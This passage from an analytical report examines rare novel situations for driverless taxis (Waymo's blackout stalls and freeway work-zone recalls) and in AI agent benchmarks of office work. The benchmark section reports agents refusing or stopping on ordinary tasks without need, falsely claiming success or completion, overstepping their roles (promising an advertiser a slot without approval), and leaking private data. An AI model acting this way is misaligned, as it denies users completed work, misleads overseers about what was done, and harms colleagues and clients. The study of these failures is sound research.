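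Immobilizations come closer to measuring novel cases, because the vehicle has met something it could not get past even with advice from a remote human. They also occur in commercial service, where the old rules required no reports. But the count will include flat tyres and computer crashes, and it will miss every novel situation that a remote adviser resolves or that the car drives through by mistake. It will also include repeats of the same problem. In 2023, activists immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which was novel the first time but soon became familiar.

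California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for how long the vehicle was stopped, what efforts failed to move it and how someone finally removed it, but no field for classifying the cause. It also has a code for clusters of several vehicles from one company stuck within 50 metres of each other, and a space for a written account. The account could show whether the situation was new, if companies describe it more fully than they described disengagements.

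Most hard braking probably involves familiar events, such as another car cutting in. The most relevant detail is the type of object the system perceived, for which California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* lists "no recognized object" as a possible answer. That answer could apply when a car brakes for an unknown kind of object, but also when it brakes for a shadow. The DMV dropped a proposed requirement to describe what contributed to each event, so its data may not distinguish the two. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many city streets.

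Mileage does not measure novelty, but it is needed to convert the other counts into rates. Since companies must now report commercial miles, the DMV can calculate immobilizations per mile for driverless taxis in ordinary service. The disengagement reports never provided a rate for real work.

Monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The DMV does not appear to have published any results by early December.

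## Driverless taxis: remote help, stranded vehicles and recalls

Driverless taxis do the commercial driving that the disengagement reports left out, and they have nobody on board to take over. When a taxi meets a difficult situation, it can ask a remote human for advice, stop, or carry on and risk a mistake. The number of requests for advice would be the closest measure of how many difficult cases occur, but the companies keep those figures secret. More is known about stranded vehicles and driving errors, because firefighters, passengers and regulators see them.

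### From the vehicle's request to its final decision

In remote assistance, a human gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle does the driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions from US senator Edward Markey, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks might need this help. Waymo's letter to Markey describes the procedure for taxis in more detail.

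The driving software sends a request for help when a situation is ambiguous. It may do so even when it could proceed confidently, because Waymo regards a second opinion as an extra safeguard. The request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are about how to get around an obstacle, while others have little to do with driving, such as whether the car is clean or still occupied.

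The software stays in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If advice arrives, which takes seconds on average, the software checks it against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter its path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested merging again, and the car did so. The agent was then available to help another vehicle.

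Companies differ in how much they let remote agents do. May Mobility's agents can authorise a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 it said it had used the tool only in training.

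The final check does not always catch bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo taxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the taxi incorrect information. Escalation to a human did not guarantee the right result even in a case as familiar as a stopped school bus.

The number of requests would therefore measure how often the software sends a request for help, not how often it encounters a novel case. It would include questions about dirty seats and many situations that the software resolved alone.

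### The figure no company would disclose

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan. None disclosed how often their vehicles needed help.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests for remote help did not matter for judging how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so their rates could not be compared.

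A common definition would solve much of the comparability problem, which is a reasonable concern given what happened with disengagements. Even without that definition, a company could publish its own trend. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs. It could also separate questions about cleanliness from questions about the road, and report how often an agent's answer changed the car's route.

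Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile, but gave no numbers or dates. The claim is plausible, since a company has an incentive to remove common causes of requests, but a lower rate could have several explanations. The cars may handle more situations correctly, or they may meet fewer difficult ones because the company has expanded into easier areas. Waymo may also have changed the software to go ahead in situations where it used to request confirmation. Of these, only expansion into easier areas involves a change in how often difficult cases occur.

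### What the staffing figures can bound

Waymo's published staffing figures put a rough limit on how often humans answer requests. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

A week has 10,080 minutes, so 70 agents can provide at most 705,600 minutes of help. If every session lasted one minute and no agent was ever idle, they could handle 705,600 requests, or one every 5.7 miles over four million miles. This is the highest possible rate under those assumptions, and the true rate could be far lower.

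The result depends heavily on how long a session lasts. Waymo told Markey that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", which would let the same staff answer many more requests. But agents need spare time to keep waits short. The 70 also include a team that handles collisions, the police and towing, and one of those events may take much longer.

| Agent time per request | Share of time agents are busy | Answered requests could come at most once every |
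|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 0.9 miles |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 1.9 miles |
| 1 minute | 100% | 5.7 miles |
| 1 minute | 50% | 11.3 miles |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 28 miles |

The staffing ratio gives a more useful limit on human attention because it does not depend on session length. There was one agent for about every 43 vehicles. If each agent helps one vehicle at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can receive help at once. Averaged over 400,000 rides, that leaves at most 106 seconds of staff time per ride. Humans therefore could not have been guiding every taxi continuously, but they could have given a brief answer on every trip.

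Neither limit applies to requests that the software resolves before an agent looks at them, since these may take no staff time. The figures also cannot show what share of the answered requests involved novel cases. If agents answered one request every 50 miles, for example, and one in 1,000 of these involved a situation new to the software, it would flag such a situation once every 50,000 miles. Waymo would need to sort its requests by type to find the share.

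The averages also don't show how demand varies. Even if seventy agents are plenty when vehicles need help at different times, they may be far too few when many need it at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police directed traffic at some junctions. Waymo's software already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

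However, the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo had introduced this precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, so many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some taxis waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion.

More than 1,500 taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. That is half the fleet Waymo reported for six cities two months later, so the figure may count some vehicles more than once. In at least 63 instances, someone had to retrieve a taxi manually, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two. Many of the 63 would probably count as immobilizations under California's newer rules, but a taxi that resumed driving after getting remote help would not.

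The stalled taxis caused harm that would not appear in crash statistics. They held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo eventually suspended its taxi service, directed the taxis to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

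A backlog can form quickly even when remote agents normally have spare capacity. In an example with invented numbers, 20 agents can each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 a minute, half their capacity. If an outage raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 vehicles every minute. After an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach an agent.

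Waymo did not publish the real numbers, but its later staffing figures allow a rough estimate of the mismatch. If 70 agents were on duty during the blackout and all of them worked on San Francisco, there would have been one agent for every 21 stalled taxis.

A backlog can also create more requests. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped taxis were blocking others. An agent might have to free one taxi before advice to the one behind it could help, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Smith wrote the first version of this analysis before Waymo had explained what happened, and also considered whether the outage had cut the taxis' wireless connections or the software had rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's account of a backlog supports Smith's suspicion about the queue, though the other problems could still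 have affected individual taxis.

### A familiar case that was new for the fleet

Waymo's taxis had a rule for the familiar case of a dark traffic light, but the smaller outages had not prepared the company for hundreds of taxis reaching dark lights at once. This overwhelmed the remote agents who were supposed to help with unusual situations.

An estimate of novelty based on earlier trips would have missed this. If Waymo had sorted trips by the situations the taxi met, dark signals would have appeared many times and added nothing to the missing mass. Waymo could instead have counted each power outage as one case, like a supplier's batch of invoices, but it would then have had far fewer cases to learn from, all much smaller than the December outage.

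A situation can be foreseeable even if it is absent from the record. Smith describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable, and had already co-written a call for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. San Francisco has obvious reasons to expect large power cuts. A planner could have estimated demand for remote help by multiplying the normal rate of confirmation requests by the number of taxis likely to meet traffic signals without power, then compared the result with the number of agents.

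Waymo says it will give its vehicles more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the signals are out. It also told city supervisors that it had changed its software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system to prioritize problems, but it would not say when it would have enough staff to guarantee better response times. The software change should prevent many unnecessary requests in the next blackout. It will also reduce requests per mile without making signal outages less common, so the falling rate that Waymo reported to Markey is a poor guide to how often its cars meet unusual situations.

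### Closed lanes on freeways

The opposite problem occurred in a long series of errors in freeway work zones, where many of the taxis kept going when they should have stayed out. The series began in Phoenix in April 2026, when six taxis drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned work zones. Five did so on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.

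On May 18, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped its freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It told the federal road safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) that the software had failed to recognise the work zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

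Waymo carried out the recall through a software update, so the cars did not have to go to a garage. The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote agents better able to help a taxi that had entered a work zone. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29. Taxis were due back on Bay Area freeways about a month later, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

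The errors returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, adds that Waymo had released another update on November 6 to reduce such errors. If so, the last three incidents came three days after the second attempt at a fix.

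On November 5, three taxis entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another taxi tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective November 11 and announced the ban on November 17 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that week it filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the taxis off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work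 zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and has given no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

These incidents were rare per mile. If Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week during the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, the 11 incidents amount to about one per 2.1 million miles. The fleet had grown since Waymo published that weekly figure, so the true rate was probably lower. But most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the important rate is the share of closures that the taxis handled wrongly. Nobody has published the number of closures they encountered, which is needed to calculate that share.

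The 13 incidents in the first recall were also clustered on three dates, and several taxis may have driven into the same closure. If one confusing arrangement of cones caused all seven incidents on May 18, an engineer should count it as one weakness that seven vehicles shared. A regulator still has good reason to count all seven, because the risk to road workers rises with the number of vehicles.

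### Novelty, or a known type with many forms

Waymo said the autumn recall dealt with "unusual circumstances", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV emphasised that the problem kept recurring. Both descriptions can be accurate, because work zones are a familiar type of case but vary widely.

The work-zone incidents are all one type if cases are grouped by the handling they need, as the accounts department grouped its invoices. In each, the taxi should stay out of the closed lane, whether a sign, a row of cones or a police car marks the closure. Waymo knew about this type before April and had certainly identified it by June, so by that standard the autumn incidents were failures on familiar cases.

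If an engineer instead treats each arrangement of signs, cones and lanes as its own type, the long tail consists of the different ways a closure can look, and some of the closures may well have been novel. The software may have learned to recognise thousands of arrangements and then encountered one that differed in an important way. A police car that slows traffic across all lanes is quite different from a row of cones, even if the correct response to both is to stay behind.

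The two causes Waymo gave in June fit these explanations differently. If a taxi fails to recognise a work zone, the zone may be of an unfamiliar kind. But if it recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid another hazard, the error is in how it ranks hazards, and training it on more images of cones would not correct that.

The problem recurred after the June recall either because the fix failed on forms of it that Waymo had already seen or because new forms appeared. Waymo could find out which by replaying the April and May incidents with the autumn software. If the software handled all of them correctly, Koopman's concern about fixing one surprise at a time would apply to the October failures. If it failed on the old incidents too, the repair would have been at fault.

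Waymo's other recent recalls also involve situations that human drivers know well.

| Recall | Situation | What the taxi could do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A school bus with flashing lights | Stop, then move off before the bus had finished |
| May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | Slow down but not stop after detecting the water |
| June 2026 | A freeway work zone | Enter and drive at speed |
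| November 2026 | A closed freeway lane | Enter and keep driving |
| November 2026 | A police officer's hand signal to stop | Fail to stay stopped |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school bus recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flooding recall. In both, the software detected the bus or the water and the taxi responded, but it did too little. Better detection of novel cases would therefore not have helped.

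A list of recalls will contain few truly novel cases even if the taxis meet many, so it doesn't show that familiar cases cause nearly all of the taxis' failures. A company can recall its software only for a defect it can describe, and it usually finds one because similar incidents have happened several times. A strange event that happened once and harmed nobody would be unlikely to lead to a recall.

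### Fewer crashes despite these failures

In July 2026, an insurance institute study found that driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo told Markey in February that its first 127 million driverless miles had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers in the same areas. It now puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

These results are compatible with the blackout and the work-zone errors because most crashes happen in ordinary situations. Human drivers crash on roads they know well because they are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. A driverless taxi has none of these problems, so it can avoid many ordinary crashes while still handling some unusual situations worse than a person would.

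Driverless taxis could have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still have more in unusual conditions. Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers have 96 crashes in ordinary conditions and four in unusual ones, while driverless taxis have a quarter as many in ordinary conditions (24) and twice as many in unusual ones (eight). The taxis would have 32 crashes in total, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 100. These numbers are invented to match the institute's result, and the real split could be very different.

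The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in the incidents above, such as a taxi blocking an ambulance without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes, so those did not add to its crash count either. The absence of collisions in 11 incidents is only weak evidence that such errors are harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, a collision risk of about 24% in each would still produce no collisions 5% of the time.

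A crash rate applies only to the driving a company chooses to do. Waymo responded to the work-zone errors by taking its driverless taxis off freeways, and it suspended service during the blackout. Both decisions were sensible, but they kept difficult miles out of the record. To predict from the crash rate how the taxis would perform on freeways, an organisation would need freeway data that includes enough closures to be informative.

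The 127 million miles behind Waymo's February figure are enough to compare serious injuries, which are much more common than deaths, but too few to compare deaths precisely. At the rate given earlier, about one fatal event per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two over that distance. A single taxi that hit a road crew could completely change the comparison of deaths while barely affecting the total number of crashes.

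## Error analyses of AI agent benchmarks

The taxi records could not be used to work out what share of freeway closures the cars handled wrongly, because nobody published how many closures they met. With a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with known right answers, researchers know how many tasks an AI agent attempted and can examine every failure. In five recent benchmarks of office work, most failures look like ordinary mistakes or poor responses to ordinary errors. But the benchmark designers left out many of the cases most likely to be novel, which limits what researchers can learn from the failures about real offices.

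### How researchers build a benchmark and code its failures

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2027) contains 420 tasks built around a simulated company with 75 employees. For each task, a language model wrote a request in Chinese, a hidden sequence of software commands to fulfil it, and the expected answer. A program ran the commands to check that they worked, and human curators repaired or removed faulty tasks. In one task, the agent must find the head of the design department, identify that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message.

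Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's records. The agent passes if a second language model accepts its answer and the final records match those the hidden commands would have produced.

A score shows that an attempt failed but not why, so researchers also sort failures into categories. Some use programs to do this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark in which a program searches the log of each failed attempt for signs such as a tool error or a missing update, then assigns one label. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the workspace before and after each attempt and assigns the first category that fits from an ordered list. These methods are consistent, but they capture only visible signs. Li and colleagues call their labels diagnostics and do not treat them as unique causes.

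Other researchers use a language model to classify errors. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcript of every failed run. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model both graded the work and chose the type of error. A model can detect a bad decision that produced no error message, but it may miss the same mistakes as the agent. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs without the list of checks and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In 39% of the lapses they did not flag, the models described the act that broke the rule and approved of it.

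People can code failures by hand too, though this is slow. Liu and colleagues did so for only two cases.

| Benchmark | Work the agent does | What the researchers tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficePrism | 420 requests, each within one department | 14 models in 124 set-ups | 76.4% of tasks |
| Thinkingbox | 507 requests from customers or staff | 14 standard models, 20 attempts per task | 66.5% of attempts |
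| AutoBuddy | 120 tasks that the agent must first find in emails, chats and files | 17 models, three runs each | A score of 0.70 out of 1 |
| CoworkerBench | 100 workdays among simulated colleagues | 11 models in 20 set-ups, three runs each | 68.2% of runs |
| Workspace-Bench | 100 tasks, from a full set of 388, that draw on large collections of files | 15 set-ups | About 60% of grading points |

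### What the agents got wrong

Liu and colleagues examined the failures of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, running in DeepAgents, a harness (software that connects a model to its tools). This combination scored 76.0%, the highest in a ranking that omitted another harness in which the same model scored 76.4%.

The agent failed 101 of the 420 tasks. Of the failures that showed up in the company's records, 60% involved the wrong record or a wrong value, 28% were required changes the agent never made, and 11% were redundant or duplicate changes. Typically, the agent confused two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter.

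The two cases checked by hand involved the same model in another harness. In one, the agent had to list employees whose contracts expired before December 31, 2025. It treated October 29 as later than December 31 and left out an employee. In the other, an employee back from leave wanted to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent entered "False" as text where the software required a true/false value. The software treated any text as "true", so the replies stayed on, but the agent reported success. Both requests were ordinary, and a count of escalations would not have included either failure.

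In Thinkingbox, agents deal with simulated customers and employees under a written company policy. Averaged over 14 models, 79.9% of failures were tool-use errors. This category covers agents that failed to recover when a lookup found nothing or the software refused an action because a precondition was missing, and agents that carried on as though the action had worked. In another 10.3% of failures, the agent changed the records incorrectly, in 7.0% it left the user's request unresolved, and in 2.9% it never made the required change.

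The share of failures involving tool-use errors was highest for strong models, at 96.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra, but strong models did not make these errors in a larger share of their attempts. Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of the time, so tool-use errors affected about 32% of its attempts. For the much weaker Grok 4.3, these errors occurred in only 69% of failures but affected about 59% of attempts.

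AutoBuddy agents have to find an employee's outstanding work before doing it. They earned full credit on 49.8% of the 4,943 tasks they found and attempted. In 17.9%, they stopped to ask a question or reported that they were blocked. They produced wrong or incomplete content in 15.0%, and chose the wrong record, audience or channel in 10.2%. In 5.3%, they claimed to have finished without making any relevant change, and in most of the remaining 1.9%, they misjudged whether a question had an answer.

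Many of the questions were unnecessary. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same account, and agents mistook these separate tasks for conflicting rules and asked which to apply. GPT-6.1 Sol found almost 99% of the tasks but stopped on 41% of those it attempted. It stopped every time on three tasks about a risk ledger, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in all nine of its attempts at them. The agents were escalating familiar cases, much as the payment software in the earlier example mistakenly flagged ordinary invoices.

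Agents also raised 1,663 false alarms, in which they flagged work that was not theirs to do. In 60% of these, the agent reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a colleague's request.

CoworkerBench focuses on this kind of judgement about other people. An agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, with language models playing its colleagues. In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a television programming director when a network broadcast displaced a local show. It updated the listings correctly and told the right departments, but it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. A contract in its files contained the information it needed to avoid this mistake. It made the same mistake in two of three runs.

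Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet on their own with the material they had, but 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people, such as whose decision something was. Barres and colleagues attribute 6,228 failed checks to the agents. In half of these, the agent left work undone, in 32% it overstepped its role or made unsupported statements, and in 18% it leaked something private.

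Agents in Workspace-Bench failed mostly by omitting important content or reasoning badly, for example by calculating a wrong total. They rarely made errors of format or procedure. They did worst when they had to combine different types of file or work out which version of a document came from which. Human experts with AI tools earned 80.7% of the grading points. The tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may come closer to the human score.

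### Sorting the failures by novelty

None of the five benchmarks has an error category for novelty, but most of their categories fit roughly into three groups: a novel situation, a known situation handled badly, and poor recovery after a surprise.

Placing a case in the first group requires a reference set to judge novelty against. Outsiders cannot check whether a kind of task appeared in a model's training data, so the practical choice is the material available to the agent, including instructions, files and tool descriptions. A situation is novel if nothing in that material covers it. By this standard, the published categories identify no novel situations. Every check in CoworkerBench cites a place where the agent could have learned what people expected of it, and the hidden commands in OfficePrism show that the agent's tools were sufficient.

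The clearest cases in the second group are failures, such as changing the wrong record, where the agent had what it needed and nothing unexpected seems to have happened. The third group is harder to identify because researchers rarely record whether something unexpected happened before the failure. The last column below is therefore an upper estimate.

| Benchmark | Failures sorted | Known situation handled badly | Possibly poor recovery |
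|---|---|---|---|
| OfficePrism | Failures in the records of one system | 71% | 28% |
| Thinkingbox | Failed attempts, average of 14 models | 20% | 80% |
| AutoBuddy | 2,483 failed attempts at tasks the agent had found | 64% | 36% |
| CoworkerBench | 6,228 failed checks | 74% | 26% |

For OfficePrism, the 28% are the changes that the agent never made. It may have given up after an error or forgotten them. For AutoBuddy, the 36% are the attempts in which the agent stopped or reported that it was blocked. Some of these involved nothing unexpected, because the agent had misread the request.

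The CoworkerBench split depends on a judgement about which kinds of failure could result from an unexpected event. The 26% includes cases where an agent missed a better option, waited past a deadline or left for the day before later messages arrived. It excludes failures such as stating a guess as fact, which a surprise is less likely to explain.

Thinkingbox is the only benchmark in which poor recovery might cause most failures, and even there the 80% figure could be much too high. A lookup may find nothing because the agent misspelled a name, an ordinary mistake. An attempt may also receive the tool-use label because of a harmless failed lookup, even though it later went wrong for another reason.

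The Workspace-Bench categories do not separate failures on novel cases from failures on familiar ones. Tang and colleagues' category of missing content, for example, covers a report that lacks a figure because the agent overlooked a familiar spreadsheet as well as one that lacks it because the agent could not read an unusual statistical file. The second could well be a novel case.

### Whether novelty explains few of the failures

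Novel situations are absent from the table partly because the researchers designed tasks and chose categories that left no more room for them than the hospital bot's fixed list of exceptions did. Repeated attempts are a better test, because if an agent completes a task once and fails it another time, the task was not entirely beyond it.

Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts in Thinkingbox but solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries. The tasks it never solved account for 10.65 of the 48.3 percentage points it lost, so about 78% of its failures were on tasks it solved in at least one other try.

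The pattern is weaker in CoworkerBench, where GPT-6.2 Astra failed 92 runs at its highest reasoning setting. It never solved 15 of the 94 tasks with three graded runs, and those 15 tasks account for 45 of the failures, or about half. With three attempts per task instead of 20, it also had fewer chances to solve each one.

An agent may get through a novel case by luck, so one success does not prove that a task is familiar. Simulated customers and colleagues can also reply differently between attempts. Repeated attempts therefore show that unreliable performance explains many failures, but they cannot rule out that novelty caused the unreliability.

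The OfficePrism results are consistent with ordinary errors accumulating over a task. The median pass rate was 83.8% for requests with a single aim, 71.8% for those in which one step depended on another, and 56.6% for more complex ones. The hidden solutions typically had one, three and seven commands, respectively. This decline is roughly what would result if each extra command added a 6% to 7% chance of failure. Longer tasks also had more conditions and longer requests, so the number of commands may not be the cause.

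Some evidence does link failures to unfamiliar tasks. In Thinkingbox, the average success rate was 58.8% on retail tasks and 33.2% on car insurance tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard online shopping. Task length cannot explain the gap, because the two sets need about the same number of actions per task (4.4 and 4.7). But the agent also had more rules to follow on the insurance tasks, where the policy document is 2,471 words long, compared with 945 for retail.

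Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of retail attempts but only 8.3% of insurance attempts, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% of retail attempts and 65.8% of insurance attempts. If unfamiliarity was the main problem in insurance, newer models have overcome much of it.

The common errors in these benchmarks are mundane, and agents often get the same task right on another attempt, so novelty plausibly causes few of the recorded failures. But a benchmark with few novel cases will show few failures caused by novelty, however badly agents handle such cases.

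### Why the rates do not carry over to real work

A benchmark's failure rate depends heavily on how its tasks were selected. Barres and colleagues started with 3,354 tasks generated by coding agents and accepted 100, each of which at least one of four models had failed at least once. Liu and colleagues also used trial results to choose 120 of their 420 tasks. Selecting tasks this way is sensible because a task that every model passes cannot show which model is better, but it can make failures much more common than they are in an office.

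If one in ten of an office's tasks resembles the CoworkerBench tasks, and an agent fails 32% of those (roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's rate) and 2% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 5%.

People find the selected tasks hard too. In CoworkerBench, professionals working alone in the agent's place fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. They were at a disadvantage because the company was new to them and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. Still, an agent's failure on such a task does not show that the person it replaced would have succeeded.

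Other design choices make benchmarks easier than real work and tend to remove novel cases. Li and colleagues discarded tasks with ambiguous goals, broken tools or outcomes that nobody could verify. Their simulated users cooperate and never change their objective. Chen and colleagues checked that every request stated the details that determined the right outcome. An accounts clerk has to handle ambiguous payment notices, and these may be the ones that need a new procedure.

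Researchers also keep the test environment fixed. CoworkerBench discarded any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written. AutoBuddy excluded failed tasks when a task completed earlier had altered the records they needed. Both rules make the scores fairer, but the excluded runs may have contained realistic surprises, since colleagues at work do not follow a script and one job often interferes with another. The tools also do not change during the test, so these benchmarks leave out much of the drift that stops RPA bots.

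These choices push the failure rate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Liu and colleagues state that OfficePrism does not estimate how common different activities are at work. Measuring how well agents perform inside companies would require records of their actual use.

General benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to particular parts of a job. Barres and colleagues compared the results of 15 models with the Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The index's correlation with how often models kept information confidential was only 0.30, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.87 for how often they passed all the other checks. A company that chose an agent by its index score would learn little about whether it would leak a client's secret. The finding is tentative because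 it rests on 36 checks, and the difference between the two correlations was no longer statistically clear when the analysis excluded the models used to select the tasks and those models' successors.

### What fixed tasks are good for

Researchers can rerun fixed tasks with one thing changed to compare causes of failure, which is a large advantage over records of real work.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of tools available for 150 tasks, raising it from an average of 158 to 898, although each task still needed tools from only one department. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points when the agent received every tool's description at the start, and by 3.1 points when it could search for tools. The requests were no more novel than before, so the extra tools probably caused the decline. A manager who saw the same decline after an office installed more software could not easily tell whether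 the new tools or a change in the work had caused it.

Scores also depended on the harness. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks in five harnesses, the best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 points. A company's agent could therefore fail more or less often after a software update even if the mix of cases stayed the same.

Barres and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned. With more reasoning, the models failed to take required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. Longer reasoning would therefore do more to prevent a forgotten email than an unauthorised promise to an advertiser.

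The same method could measure the effect of novelty, but researchers would first have to insert an unexpected event into tasks that agents already complete reliably.

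## Experiments that insert unexpected events

Researchers can measure the effect of a surprise directly by giving an agent a task, adding an unexpected event such as a pop-up or a broken tool, and checking how much more often the agent fails. In these experiments, agents perform worst when nothing looks like an error, for example when a tool returns incomplete data or a button works differently from usual. The experiments don't measure how often surprises happen in real workflows.

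### The same task with and without the surprise

Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with an unexpected event and without it (the clean run), and keep everything else the same. The difference in success rates is the effect of the event.

If an agent gets 80 of 100 invoices right, but only 60 of the same 100 when a pop-up covers part of the payment form, the pop-up caused about 20 more failures. Someone who saw only the 40 failures from the second run might blame the pop-up for all of them because it appeared every time, although about 20 would have failed anyway. If they sorted the failures by the visible mistake, such as a wrong amount, they might not blame the pop-up for any.

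Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent may complete a task once and fail when it repeats it. If the agent above has an 80% chance of getting any invoice right, a second clean round would turn about 16 of its 80 successes into failures and about 16 of its 20 failures into successes. The total would stay near 80, so researchers should compare totals and not just count the tasks that went from success to failure.

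*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 152 tasks in Android phone apps, with interruptions such as low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi and app crashes. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 122 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, a net loss of 18 tasks, or 12 percentage points. This is a better estimate of the interruptions' effect than the 32 tasks it completed only without them. It also completed 14 tasks only when interrupted, and the interruptions are unlikely to have helped, so some of the 32 losses were probably due to chance too.

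### Pop-ups and changed screens

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10 websites and gave eight models 149 tasks on them, such as making a purchase or scheduling an event. They then repeated the tasks on six altered versions of the sites. The score was the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Change to the website | Average score of the eight models |
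|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Clicks and text entries fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Text resized, and items moved or rotated | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page does not say so | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every version. The double-click rule barely slowed the students, but it halved the models' average score. A written notice on the page raised it by only five points. Without the notice, the models averaged 82 to 98 of the 100 actions allowed, so many of them probably ran out.

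The double-click rule is also the closest of these changes to a novel case, because a button that ignores a single click contradicts what a model has learned about websites. Pop-ups, by contrast, are common on the web and almost certainly appear many times in a model's training data.

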